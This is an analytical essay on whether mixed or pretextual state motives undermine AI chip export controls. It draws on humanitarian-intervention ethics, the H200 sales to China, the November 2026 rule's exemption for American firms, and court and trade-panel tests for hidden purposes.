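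Anti-intentionalism fits these wars best, and Heller's survey of later wars gives it some rough support. He cites Andreas Krieg's finding that only three of nine interventions between 1991 and 2003, those in northern Iraq, Somalia and East Timor, were primarily humanitarian. Of these, Heller counts only East Timor as a credible success, and Somalia ended in disaster. He considers the unilateral interventions in East Pakistan, Cambodia and Uganda (where Tanzania overthrew Idi Amin) the most successful, and none of the three intervening states acted primarily for humanitarian reasons. These cases are too few to show that self-interest makes a rescue work better, but they suggest that a pure motive doesn't reliably predict success.

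Jeangène Vilmer argues that selfish interventions can help people because murderous regimes tend to be dangerous neighbours, so a state that removes one for its own security may also save the population. A state with less at stake may hold back. In Kosovo in 1999, NATO bombed from high altitude to protect its own forces. According to Heller, Serbs killed nearly 10,000 Kosovar civilians in the three months after the bombing began, five times as many as before.

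Heller himself would keep unilateral intervention illegal, because he thinks genuine rescues are very rare and interventions usually make matters worse. One can agree with him about the law and still approve of what India did. The legal scholar Oscar Schachter, whom Goodman quotes, thought it better to tolerate a necessary violation than to adopt a principle that others could exploit. Governments could likewise tolerate one well-founded American rule on AI without conceding that any state may regulate data centres abroad whenever it perceives a danger.

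For AI controls, the most useful of the five standards is whether self-interest harms the outcome, because it identifies where a state's advantage and safety conflict. One such area is chip sales, where a state that wants revenue has a reason to approve sales that a state worried about misuse would refuse. BIS's decision in January 2026 to consider selling H200-class chips to China deserves scrutiny for that reason, even though it relaxed a control. Another is how the leading state uses its lead. If American companies used the extra months to build more dangerous systems sooner, the wish for a lead would defeat the safety aim, because the control would have slowed one risky developer for the benefit of another.

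### Whether pleading a good cause can restrain a state

Goodman argues that even a false humanitarian claim can restrain the state that makes it, whereas in the discussion so far such claims have seemed dangerous or at best irrelevant.

He was writing against a broad consensus. In the five years before his article, more than 133 states, with about 80% of the world's population, had rejected a legal right to intervene for humanitarian reasons without the Security Council. The main objection was that ambitious states would use the right as a pretext. Dorf on Law's *Humanitarian Intervention* (2026), which discusses the American and Israeli war against Iran, raises the same worry, citing Hitler, who claimed to be protecting ethnic Germans in Czechoslovakia, and Putin, who made a similar claim about ethnic Russians in eastern Ukraine. It also suggests that states could use an ethical norm as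 a pretext just as they could a legal one.

Goodman thinks legalising humanitarian intervention is at least as likely to discourage wars with ulterior motives as to encourage them. Leaders who use force almost always feel they must justify it to their own citizens and to other governments. To win support they have to spread their reason widely, and their supporters can come to believe it more firmly than they do. Sometimes the leaders come to believe it too. Political scientists call this *blowback*. Lord Palmerston, the nineteenth-century British statesman, knew his rhetoric differed from reality, but many of his supporters believed it, and he sometimes felt he had to act on it.

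It therefore matters which reason a leader chooses. Most wars grow out of smaller confrontations, though most confrontations end without war. Goodman uses a study by John Vasquez and Marie Henehan that sorts confrontations between 1816 and 1992 by what the challenger openly demanded. Between a major and a minor power, a dispute over territory had a 48% probability of escalating into war, compared with 12% for a dispute about the other state's regime, the category closest to a humanitarian complaint, and 9% for one about foreign policy. If a legal right of rescue led an ambitious government to complain about massacres instead of claiming land, the government would be rallying its public around an issue that less often leads to war.

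Kosovo shows how a leader might settle for less. Before the bombing, NATO demanded free movement for its forces throughout Yugoslavia and a process leading to a vote on Kosovo's future. The final terms confined its forces to Kosovo, gave ultimate authority to the United Nations and didn't mention a vote. A leader who had promised the public a piece of land would have found such concessions harder to defend.

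Goodman admits that these inferences are speculative, because none of the studies was designed to test whether pretexts lead to war. The figures may also reflect governments claiming territory precisely when they already care enough to fight, in which case a different stated justification wouldn't change the risk. Blowback can also push leaders towards war, as it did in Germany before 1914, where elites encouraged a nationalism that they could no longer contain.

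His discussion of Iraq is the most instructive part for AI. The few polls that asked found that only small minorities of Americans favoured invading to save Iraqis from Saddam. Leaders won support with claims about weapons and terrorism, so the pretext that worked was a security claim about a future danger that the public couldn't check. A government that restricts chips to prevent an engineered pandemic is making a claim much more like that one than like India's in 1971, which journalists could check by visiting the refugee camps.

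Goodman's mechanism, by which pleading a justification can bind a state, begins with a need to justify, and that need is weaker for export controls. The UN Charter forbids most uses of force, so a state that invades has to find an exception. A state that refuses export licences can say that it wants to stay ahead, as BIS more or less did in January 2026, and keep refusing them. Safety would become the reason officials had to give only if other governments accepted controls on safety grounds and resisted them on others.

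Suppose officials spent years telling the public that chip controls prevent catastrophe. Americans who believed them would object if the government later sold the same chips for profit. They would be much less likely to object if it extended the controls to harmless companies, because that would look to them like extra caution. The people with most reason to object to the extension would be data centre operators in Malaysia and users in Brazil, who can't vote in American elections. A safety justification would therefore do more to stop a state from loosening its controls for money than to stop it from making them too broad.

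The government would also never reach a point when it had plainly done what it promised. In Kosovo, Serbian forces withdrew and refugees returned, so NATO's leaders could claim success and stop. Preventing a pandemic has no comparable end point. Officials could say that the controls were working and had to continue, and nobody could prove them wrong.

Goodman's argument is more promising inside the government. He cites research on how international institutions empower experts, and a former American official's account of how human rights staff gained a role in the Bosnian peace effort once the lead negotiator understood the conflict as a human rights war. A government that justifies controls by the danger of AI-designed pathogens will similarly need people who can measure that danger. If those people have access to the evidence and a say in licensing, they can object when a rule doesn't fit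 the evidence. Anyone who wants to use the controls to gain market share will then have to overcome their objections, though they may still be overruled.

### How AI controls differ from wars of rescue

AI controls use economic pressure rather than military force, which weakens both the case for demanding pure motives and the case for overlooking impure ones. War kills people, so there is good reason to be strict about who may start one. The 2001 commission thought that sanctions could be appropriate for abuses that would never justify an invasion, such as systematic racial discrimination. By that reasoning, a chip rule needs less justification than a war. But people forgave India's and Vietnam's motives because massacres were happening, and Frowe limits her claim to cases where a state can avert significant suffering. Critics of a given chip rule dispute whether it does that.

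The commission also had in mind sanctions against governments that abuse people, and it favoured targeting the leaders and security forces responsible. Moonshot's customers haven't abused anyone, so they may be more like bystanders harmed by a justified war, who are entitled to ask whether the state could have spared them.

The two cases also differ in who benefits. India's army protected Bengalis, and Indians could have stayed safe without the intervention, although refugees were crowding into their country. A control that prevents an engineered pandemic protects everyone, including the citizens of the state that imposes it, so nobody can demand that the state have no interest in the outcome. In one respect this makes the safety justification easier to believe. Much of the suspicion about humanitarian wars comes from doubt that governments will spend money and risk soldiers' lives for strangers,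 but a government has a selfish reason to prevent a pandemic that could reach its own people. The commission made a similar point when it told sceptical voters that helping with distant crises, including pandemics, serves their own countries.

It also removes a check, the opinion of the people being protected. Bengalis could welcome the Indian army or resist it, and however badly outsiders measured their opinion, it was clear whose opinion counted most. A chip control is meant to protect humanity as a whole, which can't respond as a group. The people who can be asked are mostly those the control disadvantages. They share in the protection, but their answer will depend on whether they believe the danger exists.

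The last difference, the strength of the evidence, weakens the comparison most. The commission allowed a state to act before a massacre began, but only on "clear evidence of likely large scale killing", and it recommended impartial fact-finding where there was time. With AI, the harm may be unlikely, and experts disagree about how likely it is. If no pandemic follows, the control may have prevented one, or none may have been coming.

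Judging an intervention by its outcome works for East Pakistan because everyone could see the killing stop. Jeangène Vilmer, who defends that approach, concedes that nobody knows the outcome when a state decides to intervene, and he relies on the judgment becoming more reliable with time. Judgments of an AI control may never become reliable. Outsiders who can't wait for the results have to judge the state's forecast of the danger, and a state that benefits from the forecast has a reason to exaggerate it.

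## What a suspected pretext is evidence of

An exaggerated forecast is a problem even for people who think that motives don't matter in themselves. Kamm and Brinkmann judge a control by the reasons that support it, and those reasons are weaker if officials have exaggerated the danger. Similarly, a used-car buyer who doesn't care whether the seller is a good person would still want to know why he is in a hurry to sell, because his reason is a clue to the condition of the engine.

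Suppose a government says it restricts chips to prevent a pandemic, and people come to suspect that this is a pretext, meaning it is not the government's main reason. What they should conclude depends on what they had trusted the government to do.

### Danger, design and discretion

They may have trusted it to *describe the danger*. Officials who want a control for some other reason benefit from making the danger sound large. They can do this without lying, by asking the most alarmed experts for advice and stopping once they have an answer they like.

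A pretext can also be a sign that officials designed the rule badly, even if the danger is as large as they say. Suppose a mayor closes a road, supposedly to protect children walking to school but mainly to please friends who live on it. Cars do endanger the children, but most of the children walk along a different road. Parents who suspect the mayor's motive have a good reason to check whether he closed the road that most children use.

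The remaining worry is how officials will use their discretion later. Knowing what people intend helps others predict what they will do next, and therefore what an act is likely to lead to. Scanlon calls this the predictive significance of an intention, and accepts that intentions can indirectly affect permissibility in this way. Birch, the imaginary state that wants to dominate the chip market, might have a well-drafted rule today and still lift it next year in return for a trade deal, even though the danger had not decreased.

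The same motive can raise all these suspicions, but some may be right and others wrong. A state could describe a danger accurately, write a sensible rule and then sell exemptions from it. Limits on officials' discretion might prevent that, but better evidence about the danger would not.

### Doubting the witness without denying the danger

Critics who reason from motives may seem to commit the *genetic fallacy*, which is rejecting a claim because of its origin when that origin has no bearing on its truth. Suppose a baker who inspects her town's ovens reports a crack in a rival's flue. A neighbour dismisses the report because she wants the rival's customers. He may be right about her motive, but the flue could still be cracked.

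If the neighbour can climb onto the roof and look at the flue himself, her motives are irrelevant. They matter when he has only her word. Her report is evidence of a crack because he assumes she wouldn't have made it if the flue were sound. Her interest in the customers makes that assumption less reliable, so he should give the report less weight. He would commit the fallacy only if he concluded that the flue was sound. If he ignored her report entirely, he would return to what he believed before she spoke, and he may already have had doubts about a forty-year-old oven.

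The same goes for chips. If BIS publishes an argument that outsiders can check, they should check it, whoever wrote it. If the argument depends on secret tests of what a model can do, outsiders have to rely on the word of a source, and that source's interests affect how much to trust it. The same caution applies to anyone who gains by calling the danger small, such as a company that wants to sell the chips.

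### An illustrative calculation

A small calculation can show how far such a suspicion should change people's minds. It is purely illustrative and describes no real government.

A state restricts a chip and warns that AI poses some grave danger. Outsiders think it equally likely that the state is sincere, meaning that it mainly cares about safety, and that it mainly seeks advantage. A sincere state would agree to sell the restricted chip for a fee with probability 0.2, and an advantage-seeking state with probability 0.6. The state then agrees to sell. The probability that it is sincere falls from 0.5 to

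(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25.

The probability that the danger is real needs a separate calculation. Outsiders put it at 10% before the state said anything. A sincere state would have a 0.8 probability of asserting the danger if it is real and 0.2 if it isn't, since honest officials make mistakes in both directions. An advantage-seeking state would have a 0.9 probability of asserting it whether or not it is real, because it wants the control in either case.

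Suppose 200 out of 2,000 situations like this one involve a real danger. If every state were sincere, states would give 160 correct warnings and 360 mistaken ones, so 160 of 520 warnings, or 31%, would be right. If only half the states were sincere, there would be 170 correct warnings and 990 mistaken ones, so 15% would be right. After the sale, when only a quarter are likely to be sincere, there would be 175 correct warnings and 1,305 mistaken ones, so 12% would be right.

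| What outsiders believe about the state | Probability of the danger after the warning |
|---|---|
| Certainly sincere | 31% |
| Equally likely to be sincere or seeking advantage | 15% |
| 25% likely to be sincere, after the sale | 12% |
| Certainly seeking advantage | 10% |

The probability of danger doesn't fall below the 10% outsiders began with, however little they trust the state. If the state's claim is a pretext, it isn't evidence for the danger, but it isn't evidence against it either. Distrust of the state also doesn't weaken other evidence. If an independent panel as reliable as a sincere state examined the question after the sale and confirmed the danger, the probability would rise from 12% to about 35%.

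Whether the lost trust matters in practice depends on how likely the danger must be to justify the control. If a 5% chance is enough, the control was justified before the state said anything, and exposing its motives doesn't change that. If the chance must be 20%, the control was justified only for people who were fairly sure the state was sincere.

The example makes two assumptions that can fail. The first is that the original 10% estimate didn't come from the state. If outsiders got it from the same officials' earlier speeches, they should lower it too. The second is that a sincere state is equally likely to sell whether or not the danger is real. If it would instead sell with probability 0.02 when the danger is real and 0.22 when it isn't, the overall probability of a sale is still 0.2, but the probability of danger after a sale is slightly under 10%. This is because a well-informed state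 might have sold because it knew there was little to fear.

The result also depends heavily on the 0.2 probability that a sincere state would sell. If that probability were 0.5, the sale would lower the probability of sincerity only to about 45%. Each good innocent explanation makes it more likely that a sincere state would have done the same thing, so the act becomes weaker evidence of a pretext.

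### The sale of H200 chips to China

The United States has made a sale similar to the one in the example. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China in exchange for a 25% payment to the US government. The offer also covered the MI325X, a comparable chip from Nvidia's American competitor AMD. The administration had tightened controls on a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, in April 2025 and reversed itself within months, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), an essay critical of the H200 decision.

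The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes how the government appears to collect the money. The January 2026 rule opened case-by-case review only to chips exported from the United States, so chips made abroad must enter the country before they can go to China. The day before the rule took effect, Trump announced a 25% tariff on a narrow range of imported chips, under a law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. The White House named the H200 and the MI325X as examples. The tariff exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs and public bodies, among other uses, so in practice it seems to fall on chips bound for China. Importers can't reclaim it when they re-export the chips.

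A payment doesn't make a buyer less dangerous. A pharmacist who refuses to sell a stranger poison, then agrees for an extra 25%, either didn't believe the stranger was a murderer or didn't care enough. The other conditions of the H200 sales do more for safety. According to Pillsbury, exporters must confirm that the chips aren't for military use or for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must identify remote customers from China and seven other places.

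The government justified the sales by saying they would help the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) gave the purpose as "to strengthen national security". In it, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that controls should evolve with technology and that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser quoted by AI Frontiers, had put the economic aim more simply: "Winning the AI race = market share."

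There are several possible innocent explanations. A chip that was alarming in 2023 might have been less so once Nvidia had a newer generation to sell. A sincere government might also accept a small risk to improve relations with Beijing, if it thought a hostile and isolated China was more dangerous than one with better chips. The US and China had reached a trade truce in late October 2025, a few weeks before the announcement.

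The most interesting explanation concerns dependence on American chips. David Sacks, another presidential adviser, warned that China was offering other countries Chinese models and chips from Huawei, its leading AI chip maker. Someone worried about safety could similarly argue that a rival is easier to restrain if it depends on American chips than if it makes its own. AI Frontiers questions the factual basis. It puts Huawei's 2025 production at an estimated 805,000 AI chips, far short of demand within China, and notes that Huawei itself planned no chip to match the H200 before the end of 2027. It also reports that Chinese developers trained 100 of their 103 models of the previous year on American hardware, which suggests that the chips help them compete. Those facts weaken the argument, but officials could have sincerely believed it.

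Sales started slowly. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, came in August. American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required most of them to stay outside mainland China. By mid-November Nvidia had stopped shipping. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports sales of $2.4 billion in the latest quarter and that Nvidia left Chinese data centre revenue out of its next forecast. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says the halt raised doubts about a licensing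 arrangement that Washington and Beijing had negotiated.

A quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million, which is less than the US government spends in an hour. The amount it collected may differ, since the tariff applies to the value of the imports, but revenue is unlikely to have been the main motive. Market share and better relations with China are more plausible. The low price also suggests that officials didn't think H200s in China could lead to a catastrophe. If they had good information, that is some evidence that the danger from *these chips* was modest, as in the version of the example where a well-informed state sells because it sees little to fear. It is much weaker evidence about what a developer could do with many more chips, or better ones.

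### The exemption for American companies

The November 2026 rule raises a question of even-handedness, which is whether a state applies to itself and its allies the limits that its stated reason would require. The rule's licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries exempts recipients headquartered in the United States. Morrison Foerster says the exemption covers foreign subsidiaries of American parent companies, and Stan says it requires monthly filings.

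Suppose an American cloud company and a Malaysian one own neighbouring data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, and both order the same chips for the same kind of customer. The American company can have its chips as long as someone files the reports, while the Malaysian company has to wait for a licence. This exemption applies only to the part of the rule about the five countries. The American company is still subject to the separate limit on renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, which applies worldwide.

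The official worry is diversion, that somebody will pass the chips on to a buyer who couldn't get them legally. A company with an American parent may well be a smaller risk, because US officials can demand its records, fine its parent and prosecute its executives, all of which is harder with a private firm in Johor. To support the worry about diversion, officials can point to Megaspeed, an Asian company that Johnson writes is under investigation. It reportedly made $12 billion worth of chip deals with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China.

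The Malaysian government takes diversion seriously too. AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that the country's trade minister asked Washington for a list of these companies to help it stop people from shipping the chips onwards. Malaysia bears some of the rule's burden and has no stake in American companies' market share, so its concern is better evidence of the problem than another American statement would be. The evidence is still not ideal, because a government under threat of penalties has an incentive to look cooperative.

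However, the exemption depends on a company's nationality rather than its record, so a Malaysian operator that has never lost track of a chip needs a licence while an American one with a poor record doesn't. The exemption also excludes companies from Japan and Britain, whose governments could presumably help enforce the rules. If BIS were worried only about diversion, it could have let any company qualify by filing the same monthly reports and admitting inspectors. That would have removed much of the advantage for American firms with little loss of safety.

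BIS also linked the rule to a commercial purpose, saying in its announcement that the United States was committed to promoting "the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes" as well as preventing threats to national security. An exemption for American cloud companies serves both aims if those companies are safer, but only the commercial aim if they aren't.

The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, will accept a condition that chips American companies make in Malaysia go only to the United States, but will reject any such limit on Chinese or other foreign companies. If Anwar described the condition correctly, the risk of misuse is a poor explanation for it, since it would stop an American factory in Malaysia from selling directly to a hospital in Japan. The condition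 could help officials inspect chips before they go to other countries, but it would also secure supplies for American customers.

### Whether the rules fit the danger

It is easier for outsiders to judge whether a rule fits a risk than whether officials are sincere, because they can compare the rule's text with its stated aim. Parts of the November rule fit well. It treats linked data centres as one, which a state that only wanted to appear to act might not have bothered to do. Stan reports that it also exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. Those systems are valuable to Chinese companies, but nobody fears that they will help design a pathogen. Officials who only wanted to hurt Chinese business would have had a reason to include them.

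Other parts fit less well. The rule picks out customers by where they are headquartered and how much computing power they rent, not by how carefully they test or guard their models. If the danger is that criminals will misuse a poorly guarded model, a careless company in an unrestricted country is as worrying as a careless one in China. Headquarters location is a much better guide to the danger that the Chinese state will use advanced AI for military purposes, since Beijing can pressure companies based there. The restricted group also has more than 20 members, including Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson. The rule therefore looks better designed to deny capability to hostile governments than to prevent catastrophic misuse in general.

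The January and November rules are also hard to reconcile. In January BIS made it easier to sell H200s into China but kept a presumption against selling them to Chinese companies elsewhere. In November it restricted renting as well. Yet a cloud provider can check its customers and watch for unusually large training runs, while a seller loses control of a chip after the sale. AI Frontiers makes this argument in recommending that the United States rent chips rather than sell them.

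An H200 has at least 14,000 units of processing performance, going by the range the tariff covers, so an allowance of 100,000 chips comes to more than a hundred times the November rule's threshold of 12 million. The rules don't contradict each other, because passing the threshold only means that a supplier must apply for a licence, and BIS had licensed the H200s. But it is hard to believe both that a cluster of several hundred chips needs close attention because of what someone might train on it and that 100,000 chips are fine for a company in the same country.

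An innocent explanation is that foreign data centres can hold newer and faster chips than the H200. The direct sales were subject to a performance limit and a cap on total shipments, while a Chinese company could rent the best American chips in Malaysia without any limit. On that view, the November rule closed a gap that undermined the January rule.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly that hardware controls are a poor fit for their purpose because they rest on an outdated idea of how AI improves. Developers increasingly get more from the same chips through better algorithms. Despite the restrictions, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals. Smuggling weakens the controls further. The commentary proposes adding limits on who can use advanced systems through the cloud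 and what they can ask those systems to do.

This criticism is a reason to doubt the controls, but it is little evidence of the motives behind them. Sincere officials can choose an imprecise control because it is the one available, and chips are much easier to count than algorithms. A mismatch between a rule and its stated purpose suggests a pretext only when the errors consistently favour the state that made the rule. The November rule's exemption for American companies is an error of that kind, if it is an error, but the failure to anticipate better algorithms does not benefit those companies.

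### What officials may do with their discretion

Some evidence about discretion comes from how officials have already used it. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced in unusual weekend guidance that it would enforce licence requirements for companies headquartered in China, even when they operated elsewhere. The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) reports that the administration had left this route for AI chips open for about a year. One industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone through it.

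Although a government that feared an imminent catastrophe would be unlikely to wait a year, confusion could explain the delay as well as indifference could. The law firm Morrison Foerster says that after the administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it was unclear which parts still applied, including parts that only restated older guidance. Officials may have been slow to notice the gap they had left, or may have disagreed about it.

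The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. He may just have been clearing a backlog once the president had decided on the policy. It would be more troubling if staff had to skip checks on buyers to meet his demands, because the safety case for the sales depends on those checks and on officials being free to refuse a licence.

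Different officials were responsible for different parts of this record, since BIS didn't write the November rule itself. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The people who wrote the rule may have been more worried about Chinese AI than those who approved the H200 sales. If so, the sales are weak evidence that they were insincere. The sales are better evidence of how BIS will handle the licences.

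The controls are also already a subject of trade talks. Anwar said he had put Malaysia's position to Trump in Manila and to the US Trade Representative, who negotiates trade agreements. A government can legitimately discuss a rule with the country it affects, and Malaysia could use such talks to win better safeguards against diversion. But Chatham House observes that both the Biden and Trump administrations have seen advanced chips as a prize to restrict or bargain with. If Washington relaxed the licence requirement for Malaysia in return for better inspections, that would be consistent with the official reason for the rule. But if it did so in return for lower tariffs on American goods, the risk of diversion would not change, and the next country given that reason would have grounds to doubt it.

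## How courts and trade panels test for a hidden purpose

When someone complains that an official reason hides another one, courts and trade panels have to decide who wins, usually on incomplete evidence. They have done this in disputes about teachers, election districts and export quotas. Few of these cases involve AI, but they have forced lawyers to specify how large a role a bad purpose can play before the government loses.

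### Four thresholds

*The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives* (Verstein, 2018) compares how different areas of American law treat people who act for both a proper and an improper purpose. More than a thousand rules for such cases are possible, but Verstein found that courts commonly use only four.

The strictest test is the *any motive* rule, under which an improper purpose is enough for a violation, however minor it was. American law lets a company pay an agent to find tenants, but makes it a crime to pay for patients whose treatment will be funded by Medicare, a public insurance scheme. If a company both houses and treats recovering addicts, one commission may bring it a tenant and a patient together. The payment is illegal if the company made it partly to get the patient, even if it mainly wanted tenants and would have paid the same for them alone.

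Under the *but-for* rule, the improper purpose counts only if the person would not have acted without it. Under the *primary motive* rule, which European judges call a test of predominant purpose, the stronger purpose decides the case. American courts use this rule when a legislature redraws election districts both to weaken a racial minority, which is forbidden, and to protect its sitting members, which is legal.

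The *sole motive* rule is the most lenient because any genuine proper purpose makes a measure lawful. Under this rule, Congress may not end convicts' social security benefits solely to punish them for past crimes, but it may end them if it also wants, even slightly, to save money.

Judges can apply these rules only where the law already treats one of the purposes as improper, which is a serious obstacle to using them against an American chip control. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS issues its rules, Congress declared that national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. An American judge could therefore hardly treat the wish to stay ahead as improper, but could more easily treat a wish to enrich one favoured company as improper. People outside the United States don't have to accept Congress's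 view of which purposes are proper, and they can still use the four thresholds to think about whether advantage taints a safety rule.

### What the state would have done anyway

The classic but-for case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). Doyle, an Ohio teacher without tenure, had quarrelled with a colleague and with cafeteria staff, sworn about some students and made an obscene gesture to two girls. He had also told a radio station about a memo on how teachers should dress. The school board declined to rehire him and cited both the gesture and the call to the station, but the Constitution protected only the call.

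The trial court ordered the board to take Doyle back because his call to the station had played a "substantial part" in its decision. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. It would have left Doyle better off than if he had never called, since the board could not have dropped him even if it had good grounds. Instead, the Court required Doyle to prove that the call was a motivating factor. The board then had to prove that it would probably have made the same decision without the call.

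In a dispute about a chip control, the operator would have to show that a desire for market share helped motivate the rule. BIS would then have to show that it would have issued the same rule for safety alone. It makes sense to place that burden on BIS because it has the minutes of its own meetings and the operator doesn't. If BIS succeeds, the operator is no worse off than he would have been under a government that cared only about safety, which is close to Kamm's reason for setting intentions aside.

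But-for reasoning treats motives as causes. Katz (2018), in a reply to Verstein, argues that the law does this whatever philosophers or psychologists might think of it. Evidence of a bad motive, however vivid, therefore can't settle a but-for case alone, because judges also need to know how strong the other motive was. Verstein shows that even the Supreme Court can forget this. In *Hunter v. Underwood* (1985), it struck down an Alabama provision that took the vote from people convicted of certain crimes and was meant to exclude black voters, and perhaps poor white ones too. The Court announced a but-for test, but nobody had established whether hostility to poor whites would have been enough by itself. Similarly, if a minister boasts in a speech about market share, we still don't know whether she would have restricted chips without that motive.

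*TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) shows how the but-for test can help a government defend a security law aimed at China. Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the video app or stop operating it in the United States, because it worried that China could collect data on American users and secretly influence what they watched. The company argued that the second reason was an attempt to control speech. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law, finding that the record supported the conclusion that Congress would have passed it over the data concern alone. A state that can show one sound and sufficient reason for a chip control could defend it in the same way. Verstein's *The Failure of Mixed Motives Jurisprudence* (2018) reports that courts increasingly choose the but-for test.

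### The purpose that matters most, and when

European judges apply a different test under Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids governments to restrict rights for purposes other than those the Convention allows. The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017). Vano Merabishvili, a former prime minister, was in pre-trial detention on reasonable suspicion of various offences. 1TV's *Strasbourg Court releases decision over former Georgian PM Vano Merabishvili* reports the Court accepted that officials had secretly taken him from his cell late at night and questioned him about the death of an earlier prime minister, Zurab Zhvania, and the bank accounts of former president Mikheil Saakashvili.

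The Court held that the detention had begun for a proper purpose and later served mainly to extract information. That breached Article 18, although Georgia still had a criminal case to investigate. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 18 of the Convention* explains that the predominant purpose is the one that really moved the authorities and was "the overriding focus of their efforts". If that purpose is proper, it doesn't matter that they also wanted some other advantage. By this standard, a state could restrict chips mainly for safety and openly profit from doing so.

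The proper purpose has to remain the main one for as long as the restriction lasts. A state that adopted a chip rule in 2026 out of real concern about safety, but kept it in 2029 mainly to protect its companies' sales, would be in breach by 2029 even if the text had not changed. The but-for test in *Mt. Healthy* concerned a single decision, so it is less suited to a control that officials administer for years.

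Applicants used to find it nearly impossible to prove a hidden purpose under Article 18. According to Verfassungsblog (2017), they needed in practice direct evidence of the illegitimate purpose, such as a written agreement. The Court has since given up its general presumption that governments act in good faith. It considers all the circumstances, including how reprehensible the hidden purpose is and whether the state has a pattern of similar abuses. Strasbourg Observers (2017) described the result as an entirely new standard for cases with several purposes. The Convention doesn't bind the United States, and an applicant would need to show that a control restricted a Convention right, such as the right to property. The case is useful here as a model, but judges following it must weigh purposes against each other, which is difficult when several departments wrote the rule.

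### Evidence that doesn't depend on a confession

Officials seldom write down a motive that would lose them a lawsuit, so judges look at what surrounds a decision. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), a suburb of Chicago had refused to rezone land for low-cost, racially integrated housing. The U.S. Supreme Court remarked that public bodies rarely act for a single purpose, and it set out the kinds of evidence that could show racial discrimination was one of them:

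- *Effect.* The decision may weigh much more heavily on one group. This is rarely enough by itself, unless the pattern is too stark to have another explanation.
- *Background.* The same body may have made earlier decisions for an improper purpose.
- *Sequence of events.* It would have been suspicious if the village had suddenly changed the zoning when it learned about the housing plans.
- *Departures from procedure.* Officials may have skipped a step they normally take.
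- *Departures from substance.* The considerations that usually guide the body may have strongly favoured the opposite decision.
- *The record.* Judges can read minutes, reports and statements from the time. In extraordinary cases they may hear testimony from the officials themselves.

The housing developer lost. The village had zoned the area for single-family homes since 1959, long before anyone proposed the project, and it had handled the application in the usual way. It seemed odd to the Court that nobody had asked the village's planner for an opinion, but the developer hadn't shown what part the planner normally played, so the omission proved little.

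The November chip rule also departed from normal procedure. BIS didn't write it, and a critic could fairly ask why. White House officials may have wanted to help American cloud companies, or they may have thought BIS was too slow. Until someone finds out, the unusual authorship is about as informative as the planner's silence. The rule's effect is ambiguous too. It falls mainly on Chinese companies, as one would expect whether officials wanted to protect American sales or feared the Chinese military.

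### A contrived reason

The Department of Commerce, which includes BIS, lost the most famous recent case about pretext. In 2018 its secretary, Wilbur Ross, decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

The evidence in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) did not match the official explanation. Ross had begun working on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director didn't know why he wanted it, but thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". Commerce officials tried to get two offices that had nothing to do with voting rights to request the data, without success. Ross himself then contacted the attorney general. The Justice Department sent a letter that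 drew heavily on material from Commerce staff, and afterwards it declined to discuss other ways of getting the data it supposedly needed.

The Court accepted that officials often have unstated reasons, including political ones, and that a judge may not reject a stated reason merely because there were others. But the only reason stated in this case "seems to have been contrived". The law requires agencies to explain their decisions so that courts and the public can examine their reasons, and a made-up reason defeats that purpose. The Court therefore sent the decision back to the department, but expressly did not hold that it was invalid in substance. The department could still lawfully ask about citizenship.

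This is a duty of candour, and a government with several reasons can satisfy it fairly easily. BIS has cited military risk, national security in general and technological leadership. Even if one of these were exaggerated, it would be hard to show that all of them were invented. An agency worried about such a lawsuit has an incentive to list more reasons, which makes it harder for readers to tell which one matters.

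The operator in Johor couldn't use the ruling anyway, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's export decisions from the general statute on judicial review that the census challengers relied on. To have the rule's purpose examined, he will probably have to persuade his own government to complain to a trade tribunal.

### Why trade panels look for matching limits at home

The World Trade Organization (WTO) settles disputes through panels that decide whether a member has broken its trade commitments. Panels pay much less attention to what officials wanted than to how a measure is designed. In a 1996 case about Japanese taxes that favoured a local spirit over imports such as vodka, the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals, held that panels needn't sort through legislators' many reasons and could instead tell from a measure's design and structure whether it protected domestic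 producers.

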